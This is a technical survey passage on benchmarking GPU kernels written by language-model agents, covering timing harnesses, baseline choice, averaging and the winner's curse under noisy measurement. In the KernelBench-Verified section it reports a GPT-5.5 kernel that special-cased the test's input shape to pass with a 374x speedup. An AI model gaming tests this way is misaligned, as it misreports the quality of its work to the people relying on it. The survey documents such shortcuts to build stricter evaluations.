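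A fixed number of warm-up calls suits only kernels with certain running times, since 50 calls to a 10-microsecond kernel last only half a millisecond. KernelFoundry, by Wiedemann and colleagues, makes a preliminary measurement and then sets the number of warm-up and timed runs to fill a minimum total time. The standard timing function in TileLang, a language for writing GPU kernels, does the same with targets of 25 milliseconds for warm-up and 100 for timing.

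Repeated runs also leave data in the GPU's L2 cache, the last cache before main memory. A run that reuses the same inputs may read them from there and finish sooner than it would in an application where other kernels run in between. Changing the inputs does not fully solve this, because a neural-network layer's weights can stay in the cache. Many harnesses overwrite the cache before each timed run by filling a large buffer with zeros. Atkins and MacLeod use a 40-megabyte buffer to match the A100's L2 cache. PyTorch's `empty_cache` function only releases unused memory blocks and does not clear the L2 cache. A cold cache is not always the right choice, because a kernel that normally runs straight after the one that produced its input may find that input still in the cache.

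Some kernels change the data they work on. The kernel tested in *What Irregularity Costs* inserts entries into a hash table. If it ran again on the same table, the entries would already be there, and the measured time would cover only the lookups. The harness therefore gives each launch a fresh table.

It can also be unclear whether allocation and copying count as part of the operation. One stage of the same program had a reported time of 1.825 milliseconds on one GPU, but 82% of this was the transfer of results to the host. The kernel and its memory allocation took only 0.319 milliseconds. On the other GPU, the transfer took 97% of the reported time. The two GPUs seemed to differ in speed because their connections to the motherboard had different widths. Including or excluding these steps can be legitimate if the harness treats the baseline and the candidate the same way. *Ask, Don't Equip*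 (2026), a list of questions for kernel-writing agents, has the agent check for copies, counter resets and set-up work outside the kernel.

A GPU's clock rate changes with temperature and power. *What Irregularity Costs* recorded a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz within one session, enough to make a kernel limited by arithmetic run up to 1.8 times as fast. If a harness times the baseline first and the candidate afterwards, such a rise makes the candidate look faster relative to the baseline than it is. The harness can instead alternate between them and vary which one goes first.

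The timing harness can also lock the GPU's clock rate. Atkins and MacLeod recommend a rate well below the maximum, because a GPU locked near its maximum may still slow down to avoid overheating. However, a low rate slows arithmetic more than access to main memory, so it can change which of two kernels is faster.

Other programs on the GPU can distort a measurement more than any of these settings. In *What Irregularity Costs*, an unrelated job once caused a kernel that takes 0.044 milliseconds to be measured at 4.455 milliseconds. The harness now does not start if another process holds much of the GPU's memory. *KREX* (2026), a system for testing kernels on shared GPUs, reserves exclusive use of the GPU only for timing, because another job can delay a correctness check but not change its result.

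### Repeats and averages

In the workload that *KREX* measured, the timed loop took only 8.5% of a typical test command, so extra runs add little time. The harness must then reduce the readings to one number. In MLC's 20 readings on the B200, the median was 105.2 microseconds, the minimum 103.1 and the maximum 131.2. If 19 readings were 105.2 and one was 131.2, the mean would be 106.5, so a single interruption would raise the mean by more than 1% but leave the median unchanged. The median is therefore a good default for ranking candidates. The mean is better when the slow runs are part of the kernel's normal behaviour and the application has to wait for them. The minimum removes most outside interference, but it also discards delays that the kernel itself causes. It also tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so two minimums are comparable only if they come from equal numbers of runs.

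### Three published protocols

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from real AI models. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes how running time is measured in a test of kernel-writing agents, and the table gives its method for tasks in Triton, a Python-based kernel language. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) tests scientific kernels on Apple chips, which have their own timestamps instead of CUDA events.

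| | *SOL-ExecBench* | AMD | Gallego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | CUDA events | Replays of a CUDA graph | GPU start and end timestamps |
| Warm-up runs | 10 per trial | 10 | 3 |
| Timed runs | 50 in each of 3 trials | 100 replays of about 1 millisecond, each containing many calls if the kernel is short | 10 |
| Reported time | Mean across trials | Mean per call | Median |

*SOL-ExecBench* and AMD's method could rank a pair of short kernels differently. *SOL-ExecBench* clears the L2 cache before every timed run by zeroing a 256-megabyte buffer, and it copies the inputs to new addresses. AMD's method runs the same kernel repeatedly in a graph, so later calls may read their inputs from the cache. A candidate that reads memory inefficiently would lose less time under AMD's method. However, AMD's method is better at removing launch overhead, which event timing can still include if the host submits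 work too slowly.

*SOL-ExecBench* also locks the clock, at 1,500 megahertz on a B200. Gallego found that results for a single input size, as a share of the chip's peak, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as temperature and cache contents changed. He therefore remeasured the final kernels and their starting versions in one session and relied on the ratios between them.

Results from the same benchmark may come from different timers. The original KernelBench paper used wall-clock time, but KernelBench's *Evaluation* page now lists CUDA events, Triton's timing function and end-to-end host time as options. Some tools also switch timers automatically. FlashInfer's profiler-based timing function switches to events or a CUDA graph, with a warning, if the profiling library is missing. AMD's harness switches to events when it cannot record a graph, and stores the timing method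 with each result.

### A measuring procedure

The following steps suit a harness that compares a candidate kernel with a baseline on an NVIDIA GPU.

1. Define the operation. Decide whether it includes allocation, copies, data conversion and resets, and apply the same boundary to both programs.
2. Compile both programs and check their outputs before timing either one.
3. Reserve the GPU, lock its clock below the maximum, and record the actual clock rate and temperature during the test.
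4. Allocate the buffers in advance, unless allocation is part of the operation. Then run each program until its readings stop falling.
5. Before each timed run, restore any data that the kernel changes. Clear the L2 cache if the application would normally find it cold.
6. Make the GPU wait while the host queues a start event, the kernel and an end event. If a warm cache is acceptable and the kernel takes only a few microseconds, put many calls in a CUDA graph instead, and divide by the exact number of calls.
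7. Synchronize after the end event, and only then read the elapsed time.
8. Alternate between baseline and candidate over several rounds, and change which one goes first.
9. Compare the medians, and store all the readings together with the timer, cache policy, clock setting and software versions.
10. Time the complete call with a synchronized host clock as well. If this reading is much longer than the event time, look for launch overhead or for work that falls outside the events.

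## From running time to speedup: baselines, problem sizes and averages

A harness that follows these steps produces two medians, one for the baseline and one for the candidate. The speedup is the baseline's median divided by the candidate's, so a slow baseline raises it as much as a fast candidate does. A candidate that takes 2 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.5x over a 3-millisecond baseline. If a different PyTorch setting halves the baseline's time, the same candidate has a speedup of 0.75x.

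Within a search on one task, the baseline does not change which candidate wins, because the harness divides the same baseline time by each candidate's time. The baseline matters when a score has a threshold, such as KernelFoundry's cap at 2x, or when someone reports the final speedup as a result.

### Choosing a baseline

PyTorch's default mode, eager execution, runs the reference program one operation at a time and launches separate kernels for each. Many of these kernels are vendor code, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication, so the eager baseline is already close to an expert one on a task that consists of one multiplication. The baseline is weaker on a sequence of operations because eager execution writes every intermediate result to memory.

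The second common baseline is torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which examines the whole sequence of operations before running it and can fuse them. Ouyang and colleagues leave its compile time out of the measurement. Some searches instead use an expert-written library as the baseline, as K-Search did with FlashInfer.

A fourth baseline is eager PyTorch with TF32 switched on. TF32 is a number format with the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers (float32) but fewer significant digits. It lets the GPU multiply float32 matrices on its Tensor Cores, units that process small blocks of a matrix at once. Every NVIDIA data-centre GPU since the A100 supports TF32, and one line of code enables it. *KernelBench-Verified* puts the speedup at up to 8x for multiplications limited by arithmetic, with a negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks.

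No single baseline is the hardest to beat on every task. In early 2025, Ouyang and colleagues compared the same kernels against several baselines. Each figure below is the share of tasks with a kernel that was correct and faster than the baseline.

| Baseline | DeepSeek R1, Level 1 | DeepSeek R1, Level 2 | OpenAI o1, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| torch.compile, default | 38% | 37% | 19% |
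| torch.compile, CUDA graph backend | 42% | 52% | 37% |
| torch.compile, maximum tuning | 42% | 29% | 8% |

torch.compile adds a small overhead to each call, which outweighed its gains on many of the short tasks in Level 1. DeepSeek R1 therefore looks three times as successful on Level 1 against torch.compile as against eager PyTorch. On Level 2, where fusion helps, o1's success rate against torch.compile with maximum tuning was a third of its rate against eager PyTorch.

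The right baseline depends on what the user would otherwise run. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that KernelBench's reference programs are naive PyTorch, not optimized CUDA. Such code is more typical of a small research group than of a large AI company. METR estimated that the cost of using o3-mini to optimize a task is recovered after an average of 27 hours of running time on an H100. That estimate applies to a group that would otherwise run plain PyTorch. A company with hand-tuned kernels needs to compare against those kernels.

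### KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified*, published by researchers at Meta and Stanford in July 2026, measures how much the baseline affects recent models' speedups. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote CUDA kernels for KernelBench's tasks, and the researchers timed the kernels on H200 GPUs. Each model made five independent attempts per task without seeing compiler errors or timings, and the fastest correct attempt counted. The baseline was eager PyTorch with TF32 instead of the standard protocol's full float32.

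The researchers also made the correctness test stricter. The standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The new test used four versions of them: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with the sign reversed. A kernel that failed on any version did not count towards the speedup. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If the input had the exact shape used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. It recorded a speedup of 374x but failed when the signs were reversed.

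With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. It was still the best of the seven; the others ranged from 0.47x to 0.80x.

Most of the drop in speedup came from the new baseline. On Level 2, enabling TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85x. On Level 1, the stricter tests cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90x. TF32 accelerates only matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate the running time of many Level 2 tasks. Level 1 has more simple operations, such as ReLU, for which shortcuts are easy to write. Across all 250 tasks, the new baseline alone at least halved some model's speedup on 53, the new tests alone caught some model's kernel on 29, and both happened on 6.

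One objection is that a kernel written in full float32 is now compared with a baseline that uses less exact arithmetic. To avoid this, the researchers ran a second comparison with both sides in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.90x, 1.63x and 1.12x on the three levels, so a model can beat a baseline that already uses Tensor Cores. The averages include only correct kernels, and GPT-5.5 produced these for only 84.5% of Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% before, so the two Level 2 averages cover different sets of tasks.

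The paper's explanation for the improvement is also incomplete. On one task, fusing four operations that follow a matrix multiplication gave a speedup of 0.21x with TF32 and 1.70x in BF16. The researchers argue that the multiplication finishes sooner in BF16, so the operations that fusion speeds up account for more of the running time. But they estimate that the multiplication takes 0.8 of 0.95 milliseconds with TF32 and 0.4 of 0.55 in BF16, so removing everything else would give speedups of at most 1.19x and 1.38x. Some other difference between the two kernels must account for much of the gap.

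*KernelBench-Verified* also recorded peak memory, which a speedup doesn't measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of Level 1 tasks but on only 36% of the complete networks in Level 3. Some kernels saved both memory and time. One GPT-5.5 kernel fused seven steps of one operation and ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch in about half the memory. Other kernels used more memory and ran slower. Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that cuBLAS already handles with little overhead, which raised peak memory by 81% and cut the network's speed to about a quarter of what it had been.

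These results describe what a model can write in a single turn. They do not cover searches that test and revise a kernel, which are the main use of measured fitness. The study used only one type of GPU and no training workloads. The researchers expect that a stricter baseline, torch.compile, would widen the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

### CUDA Agent's results

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much larger speedups from a system that revises its code. They trained a ByteDance language model by reinforcement learning to write, test and profile kernels on H20 GPUs. In the evaluation, the model could take up to 200 turns per task and was scored on the version with the largest speedup over torch.compile.

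| KernelBench level | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile | Speedup over eager PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 1.87x | 2.48x |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2.80x | 3.27x |
| 3 | 94% | 90% | 1.52x | 1.80x |
| All | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11x | 2.60x |

The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels. The paper's abstract gives the shares of kernels faster than torch.compile as 100%, 100% and 92%, but only the lower figures in its results table agree with the overall 96.8%.

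CUDA Agent's 2.60x and GPT-5.5's 0.88x are weak evidence about which model is better, because they were measured under very different protocols. Dai and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 through their 200-turn procedure, without special training, and it averaged 1.46x over torch.compile. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 0.60x in *KernelBench-Verified*, with one turn and a TF32 baseline. An older model is unlikely to write better kernels, so the procedure probably explains most of that difference. Dai and colleagues also used a different correctness test, checking five random inputs per task under KernelBench's original rules. *KernelBench-Verified* did not retest CUDA Agent's kernels. Timing them against a TF32 baseline and checking them on all four kinds of input would show whether the 2.11x holds.

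CUDA Agent also used baselines to set the reward in training. The model received −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if the kernel took at least about 5% less time than eager PyTorch, and 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin. Dai and colleagues chose these steps because tasks differ in how much speedup they allow, so rewarding the raw ratio favours easy tasks and outliers. When they trained with the raw ratio instead, only 60.4% of kernels beat torch.compile, and the average speedup over it was 1.25x. However, a stepped reward depends heavily on its baselines, because if both are slow, a mediocre kernel receives the full 3 points and improving it would not raise the reward.

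### Problem sizes and trivial tasks

Even with a good baseline, a task can be too short to give a useful speedup ratio. To reduce the effect of launch overhead, Stanford's KernelBench v0.1 shrank or enlarged Level 1 and 2 tasks to run for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and multiplying two square matrices went from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds. A launch overhead of 10 microseconds would be most of the old ReLU time but about 0.1% of the new one.

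The larger tasks measure kernel code better, but saving a kernel launch barely changes the speedup on them, and that saving may be what matters in an application with small inputs. Speedups from before and after the switch to larger tasks are also hard to compare, even though both are called KernelBench results.

Other tasks had answers that a program could produce with almost no work. One example is the average of a softmax, a function that turns a list of *n* numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is always 1/*n*. METR removed tasks whose outputs barely changed with the input, were nearly uniform along one dimension, or lay within 0.01 of zero. KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass tasks of the last kind.

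METR counts 45 removed tasks out of 250, while Stanford counts 43. Stanford repaired tasks where it could and kept some that METR had flagged because real models contain similar operations. It replaced only those it could not fix, such as a product over many numbers.

A few trivial tasks can noticeably change an average. *KernelBench-Verified* excluded three Level 2 tasks whose correct answer is zero for any input. GPT-5.5 had written kernels that simply returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Including these tasks would have raised GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85x to about 0.98x. The kernels are correct, but their speedups come from a flaw in the tasks, not from skill at writing kernels.

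### How averaging changes the claim

Suppose a system produces correct kernels for three tasks. Two take twice as long as the baseline, a speedup of 0.5x, and the third has a speedup of 100x.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 33.7x |
| Geometric mean | 2.9x |
| Geometric mean, counting slower kernels as 1x | 4.6x |
| Median | 0.5x |
| Share of tasks faster than the baseline | 33% |
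| Total baseline time divided by total candidate time, for equally long tasks | 0.75x |

If each baseline takes 1 millisecond, the three baselines take 3 milliseconds in total and the new kernels take 4.01. The new kernels are therefore slower overall, even though their ordinary mean speedup is 33.7x. METR counts slower kernels as 1x, which assumes that the user keeps the original code wherever the new kernel is slower. This policy is sensible, but it means the average can never fall below 1x. In this example, the policy reduces the total to 2.01 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.5x.

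The same effects appear in real results. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their search system on KernelBench's 100 Level 2 tasks with several language models. These are the speedups over eager PyTorch on an A100.

| Summary | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 22.2x | 28.0x |
| Geometric mean | 2.75x | 2.55x |
| Median | 1.68x | 1.68x |
| Share of tasks more than twice as fast | 39% | 41% |

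Claude leads by the ordinary mean, GLM-5 leads by the geometric mean, and their medians are equal. A few extreme values produce the large ordinary means. These may include speedups on the tasks that always return zero, since the set includes all of Level 2. When Zeng and colleagues used torch.compile as the baseline, GLM-5's ordinary mean rose to 24.7x, but its geometric mean fell to 2.44x and its median to 1.43x.

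Geometric mean speedups, unlike arithmetic means, can also be converted from one baseline to another by division. Dividing CUDA Agent's 2.60x over eager PyTorch by its 2.11x over torch.compile gives 1.23x, the geometric mean speedup of torch.compile over eager PyTorch on the same tasks.

KernelBench's fast_p is the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds the threshold *p*, so it doesn't average speedups. An extreme speedup counts no more than one just above the threshold, and a failed task lowers the score. But the measure ignores how far a kernel falls short. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 beat the baseline on 65% of Level 2 tasks and only 32% of Level 3 tasks, yet its geometric mean speedup was lower on Level 2 (0.85x against 0.92x). Reporting both measures shows that its Level 2 kernels beat the baseline more often, but that those slower than the baseline were further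 behind it.

The average speedup of correct kernels can also rise when slow kernels fail the correctness check. When *KernelBench-Verified* tightened the permitted numerical error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The stricter limit removed mostly slow kernels that add up long lists of numbers, where rounding errors accumulate. An average over correct kernels should therefore be reported with the share of kernels that were correct.

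### From one kernel to a whole program

A faster kernel shortens only its own part of a program's running time. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If the kernel takes a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}, \qquad \text{fraction of time saved} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

AlphaEvolve made a kernel 1.23x faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the second formula, the original kernel took 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23), or about 5%, of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. KernelFoundry's 7.9x faster kernel shortened a pass through Llama 3.2 by 8%, so the original operation took about 9% of the pass.

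Amdahl's law assumes that the kernel speeds up as much in the program as in the test, and that the rest of the program runs as before. Zeng and colleagues give an example where this fails. An automatically written kernel for one convolution layer of an image network was substantially faster than the original when tested alone, but it made the complete network slower. The isolated test used a cold cache. In the network, the original code's input was still cached, so that code ran faster than it had in the test.

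They also describe kernels that pass an isolated test but fail in other ways. One kind reads past the end of its data, which is harmless when the neighbouring memory is valid but can crash the full model. Another speeds up attention while a language model processes its prompt, but not while it generates tokens one at a time afterwards.

LLM4LLM therefore starts with the user's own program. It profiles a language model as it runs, selects the modules that take the most time, and searches for faster kernels using inputs recorded from that run. It then inserts each promising kernel into the model and keeps it only if the output is still correct and the whole model's running time falls by at least a set amount.

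All ten language models that Zeng and colleagues tested ran faster than under eager PyTorch, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.91x on an A100 and 6.98x on an H100. The system rejects kernels that do not help the full model, so we can't tell from these results how often isolated speedups carry over to it. Useful gains remained after the rejections, though some were much smaller than the isolated speedups. On the A100, a new kernel for the main module of RecurrentGemma ran 6.85 times as fast on its extracted task, while the complete model gained 1.83x with 2 billion parameters and 1.24x with 9 billion. If that module accounted for the whole gain and had the same speedup in both versions, then by Amdahl's law it took 53% and 23% of the original running time.

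The largest gains again depend on the baseline. The four Llama and Qwen models sped up by 1.79x to 3.78x, and the Mamba models, which use a different architecture, by 6x to 33x. The baseline, eager PyTorch, does not use the fast kernels that engineers have already written for Mamba. Zeng and colleagues found that their own kernels were competitive with these and with FlashAttention in some settings and slower in others.

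One Mamba result also depends on an oddly slow baseline. The eager version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 959 milliseconds on the A100 but 1,446 on the newer H100. LLM4LLM's version took 50.5 milliseconds on the H100, a speedup of 28.6x. If the eager version had matched its A100 time on the H100, the speedup would have been 19x.

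## Timing noise and the choice of the fastest candidate

Every speedup in the previous section is a ratio of two measured times, and timing the same two programs again would give a slightly different ratio. These errors do not simply average out in a search, because the search keeps the candidate with the shortest measured time. That time may be short because the code is faster, because the measurement happened to come out low, or both.

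### Why the same program takes different times

Changes in clock rate and interference from other jobs cause some of the variation. Two GPUs of the same model can also run at different speeds. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, collected more than 18,800 hours of data at five large computing centres. Among identical GPUs in one cluster, performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, and outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU. *PAL* (2024), a paper on a job scheduler that allows for these differences, attributes them partly to manufacturing variation, power and temperature limits, and uneven cooling. The differences persist from day to day, so repeated runs on one GPU will not reveal them. Programs that do a lot of arithmetic vary most, according to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), because the GPU adjusts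 its clock rate to control power.

Some searches, such as KernelFoundry, can spread their timing over several GPUs of the same model. If two candidates run on different GPUs, an 8% difference between the devices can outweigh a real difference between the programs. The harness can also time the baseline on each GPU and compare speedups instead of times. This removes much of the error, but some remains because a slow GPU does not slow every program equally.

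The order in which programs or parts of a chip start can also change the measured time. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a competition whose grader ran each kernel three times. For one kernel, the first run was the slowest in all 37 submissions that Chun checked. The first run always used the same input data, so either the order or the data could be the cause.

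### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a measurement reduces an error only if the error changes between runs. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, found large errors that stay the same. They timed 12 programs from a standard benchmark suite on lightly loaded machines to test whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at its optimization level O3 than at O2. They varied two things that should not affect the answer: the order in which the linker joins the compiled files into a program, and the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings that a Unix system passes to every program.

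The speedup from O3 for a program called perlbench ranged from 0.92x to 1.10x across 33 link orders, with five runs at each optimization level. Each result was consistent across its repeated runs, so more runs with an unlucky link order would only have confirmed the wrong answer. For another program, lbm, changing only the size of the environment variables moved the speedup between 0.88x and 1.09x.

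Both changes shift code or data to different memory addresses. Unix loads the environment variables ahead of the stack, which holds a program's local variables, so longer environment variables move the stack. When Mytkowicz and colleagues fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment variables into another part of memory. Changing the link order moves the code. In a simulated processor, one program's speed depended on whether a frequently repeated loop fitted into a single cache block.

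A search that edits source code keeps changing the program's memory layout. An edit that does nothing useful may shift a loop to a better address and get a better score as a result. That gain may vanish after the next edit or on another computer. The best link order for perlbench on a Pentium 4 was not the best on a Core 2. These experiments covered only CPU programs, so they do not show how large the effect is for GPU kernels.

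Averaging over all 12 programs did not solve the problem, because the mean speedup still varied by 7% across 66 setups. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the setup deliberately. For perlbench they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran each version three times in each of the 484 setups (1,452 runs per version), and estimated the speedup from O3 at 1.007x, plus or minus 0.003. That many runs would rarely be practical for every candidate in a search, but might be for the program finally reported.

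### Measured sizes of the noise

Timing a program against itself shows how much error a harness makes, because the correct speedup is 1x. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 programs against themselves with Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool. They measured a mean speedup of 1.12x with a standard deviation of 0.36. Part of the excess in the mean comes from averaging ratios, because a pair at 2x and a pair at 0.5x average 1.25x. The top 5% of pairs, which a search would have kept, showed a speedup of 1.91x.

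Shypula and colleagues wanted to train language models on edits that make programs faster, and false speedups would have contaminated the training data. They therefore measured running time in gem5, a detailed processor simulator, instead of timing programs on real hardware. A deterministic program takes exactly the same simulated time on every run, and other researchers can reproduce the result without owning the same hardware.

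A more careful protocol on real hardware gives smaller errors. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 32 scientific applications that run on ordinary processors. Its scoring program alternates between the original program and the candidate and reserves physical cores for them. When it scored each original program as if it were a candidate, the speedups ranged from 0.923x to 1.017x, with a median of 0.999x. The typical error was close to zero, but one unchanged program appeared almost 8% slower.

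They also rescored 173 finished submissions from two agents twice each, without changing the code. For a typical submission, the standard deviation of the speedup was about 3% of its mean. Ten submissions passed the correctness check in one scoring and failed it in the other. Seven of them had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run in one of the scorings. An agent's overall score is the average share of running time that it saves, and rescoring the same programs changed this by about 1.5 percentage points. Running the agents again from the start changed it by 2.5 to 4.4 points, so randomness in the search affected the score more than timing noise did.

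Benchmark averages can look steadier than this. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a test of edits to real software projects, reports that its overall score varied by less than 0.5% across three runs. It attributes this to dividing each running time by an expert's. Averaging over many tasks seems a likelier explanation, since a ratio of two independently noisy times is noisier than either one. A search on a single kernel has only one task, so it can't reduce noise this way.

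### The winner's curse

Suppose a search times *K* candidates that are all equally fast. Each measured gain is then pure error, and we can write it as *σZ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *Z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The search picks the candidate with the largest measured gain. On average that gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le K} \sigma Z_i\right] = \kappa_K\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\right]$$

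The factor *κ* depends only on the number of candidates.

| Candidates | *κ* | Apparent gain of the winner with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |

With 2% timing noise, the winner among 16 equally fast candidates appears about 3.5% faster than the others purely by chance. Each measurement is unbiased, but choosing the fastest candidate and taking its measured time at face value introduces a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse.

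*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions and shows that the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth zero and the noise has a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) extends this analysis to searches in which a language model proposes changes and the loop keeps whatever scores better.

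Real candidates also differ in true speed. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true gains and *e* that of the noise. If both are roughly normal, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). The best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

This shrinkage factor is the share of the measured differences that is real. The next table applies it to the best of 16 candidates with 2% noise.

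| True spread *s* | Shrinkage factor | Measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 18.1% | 17.4% | 0.7% |

Only noise that differs between candidates belongs in *e*. An error in a shared baseline reading distorts the reported gain but not the ranking.

Assuming normally distributed errors is also a simplification. Interruptions can make a run much longer, but little can make it much shorter, as in MLC's readings on the B200. With such errors, the winner's measured time falls below its true average by less than the formula predicts for the same standard deviation.

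Hu and Tang checked their model on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own prompts, which were scored on accuracy rather than running time. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions it had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A search scored on running time has the advantage that most of the error changes with each new run, apart from effects such as memory layout, whereas asking the same questions again repeats the same error.

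### How a lucky reading affects later generations

Many searches store the winner's time and compare later candidates with it. If the stored time is 3.5% too short, a new candidate that is truly 2% faster than the winner will usually lose. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a severe case from a search that edits the software around a language model. One lucky result caused the search to reject the next eight candidates, although all were within noise of it.

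That search now measures every accepted version again before it evaluates the next candidate. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were accepted, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they were measured again. These are also task scores, not running times.

Fresh measurements alone do not prevent bad acceptances. A candidate that is truly slower than the current best by one standard deviation of the noise will still measure faster 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 2% noise, this candidate is 2% slower but appears about 1% faster. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first one were real improvements. A search that receives mostly harmful proposals can make the code steadily slower while recording every accepted change as a gain.

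### Large differences early, small ones late

Timing noise matters little when candidates differ widely in speed, as they often do in the first round. In *KernelBrain*, Che and Peng (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 20 to 30 kernels for each of six tasks and timed them on an A100 GPU. On an attention task, the fastest kernel ran 30.9 times as fast as the slowest, a range so wide that a single rough reading is enough to discard the worst candidates. The range was more than sixfold on two other tasks, but only about 1.3-fold on softmax.

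Later improvements are usually much smaller. On one of Chun's kernels, most single changes gained 1.5% to 3%, about as large as the 3% variation that Liu and colleagues measured. A harness accurate enough for the first round may therefore choose among later candidates largely at random.

The noise also depends on the kernel and the input size. Che and Peng compared each kernel's median time with its 99th percentile, the time that only 1% of runs exceed. The 99th percentile was 1% above the median for a large softmax but 25% above it for the smallest input to a normalization kernel. They warn that such differences can change the ranking of candidates with similar times.

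### Remedies and their costs

More runs reduce the random part of the error. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a mean over *r* runs is *σ*/√*r*, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Suppose a harness should detect a real gain 80% of the time and accept a useless change only 5% of the time. With 2% noise per run, each program needs roughly this many runs:

| True gain | Runs of each program |
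|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 3% | 6 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 200 |

If a program takes a minute to run, 200 runs take more than three hours. Runs in quick succession also share temperature, clock rate and memory layout, so they are not fully independent. Spreading them over several sessions makes them more independent but adds set-up time.

Racing saves runs by stopping weak candidates early. KernelBrain times new kernels over 4 iterations, the better ones over 16, and the finalists over 60. In one search for a matrix-vector kernel, 16 programs passed the first tests, 7 reached the second stage and 3 reached the last. That takes at most 356 timed iterations per input size, compared with 960 if all 16 programs had received 60. However, a noisy first reading can eliminate a good kernel. With four iterations, a single run that takes 25% longer raises the mean by 6%. This is harmless on the attention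 task but less so on softmax, where all the candidates have similar running times. KernelBrain matched or beat KernelAgent, a rival search system, on all six tasks and needed 17% to 48% less time on five of them. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of this came from racing.

A minimum effect size costs no extra runs. Liu and colleagues used one when they looked for better compiler settings, and kept the simpler configuration if it was within 2% of the fastest. But a fixed minimum also rejects real gains below it, and many small gains can add up to a large one. Hu and Tang derive a threshold from the quality of the proposals. If the average proposed change has a true effect *μ* and the noise is independent between candidates, the search should accept a measured gain only above

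$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average change makes the program 1% slower and the noise is 2%. The threshold is 1% if the true effects have a standard deviation of 2%, but rises to 4% if their standard deviation is 1%. A search needs earlier measurements to estimate *μ* and *s*. The rule also maximizes only the expected gain of the next step. A strict rule prevents some false gains but also rejects real ones, and in Hu and Tang's prompt experiments, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested did better over a whole run than keeping the best score.

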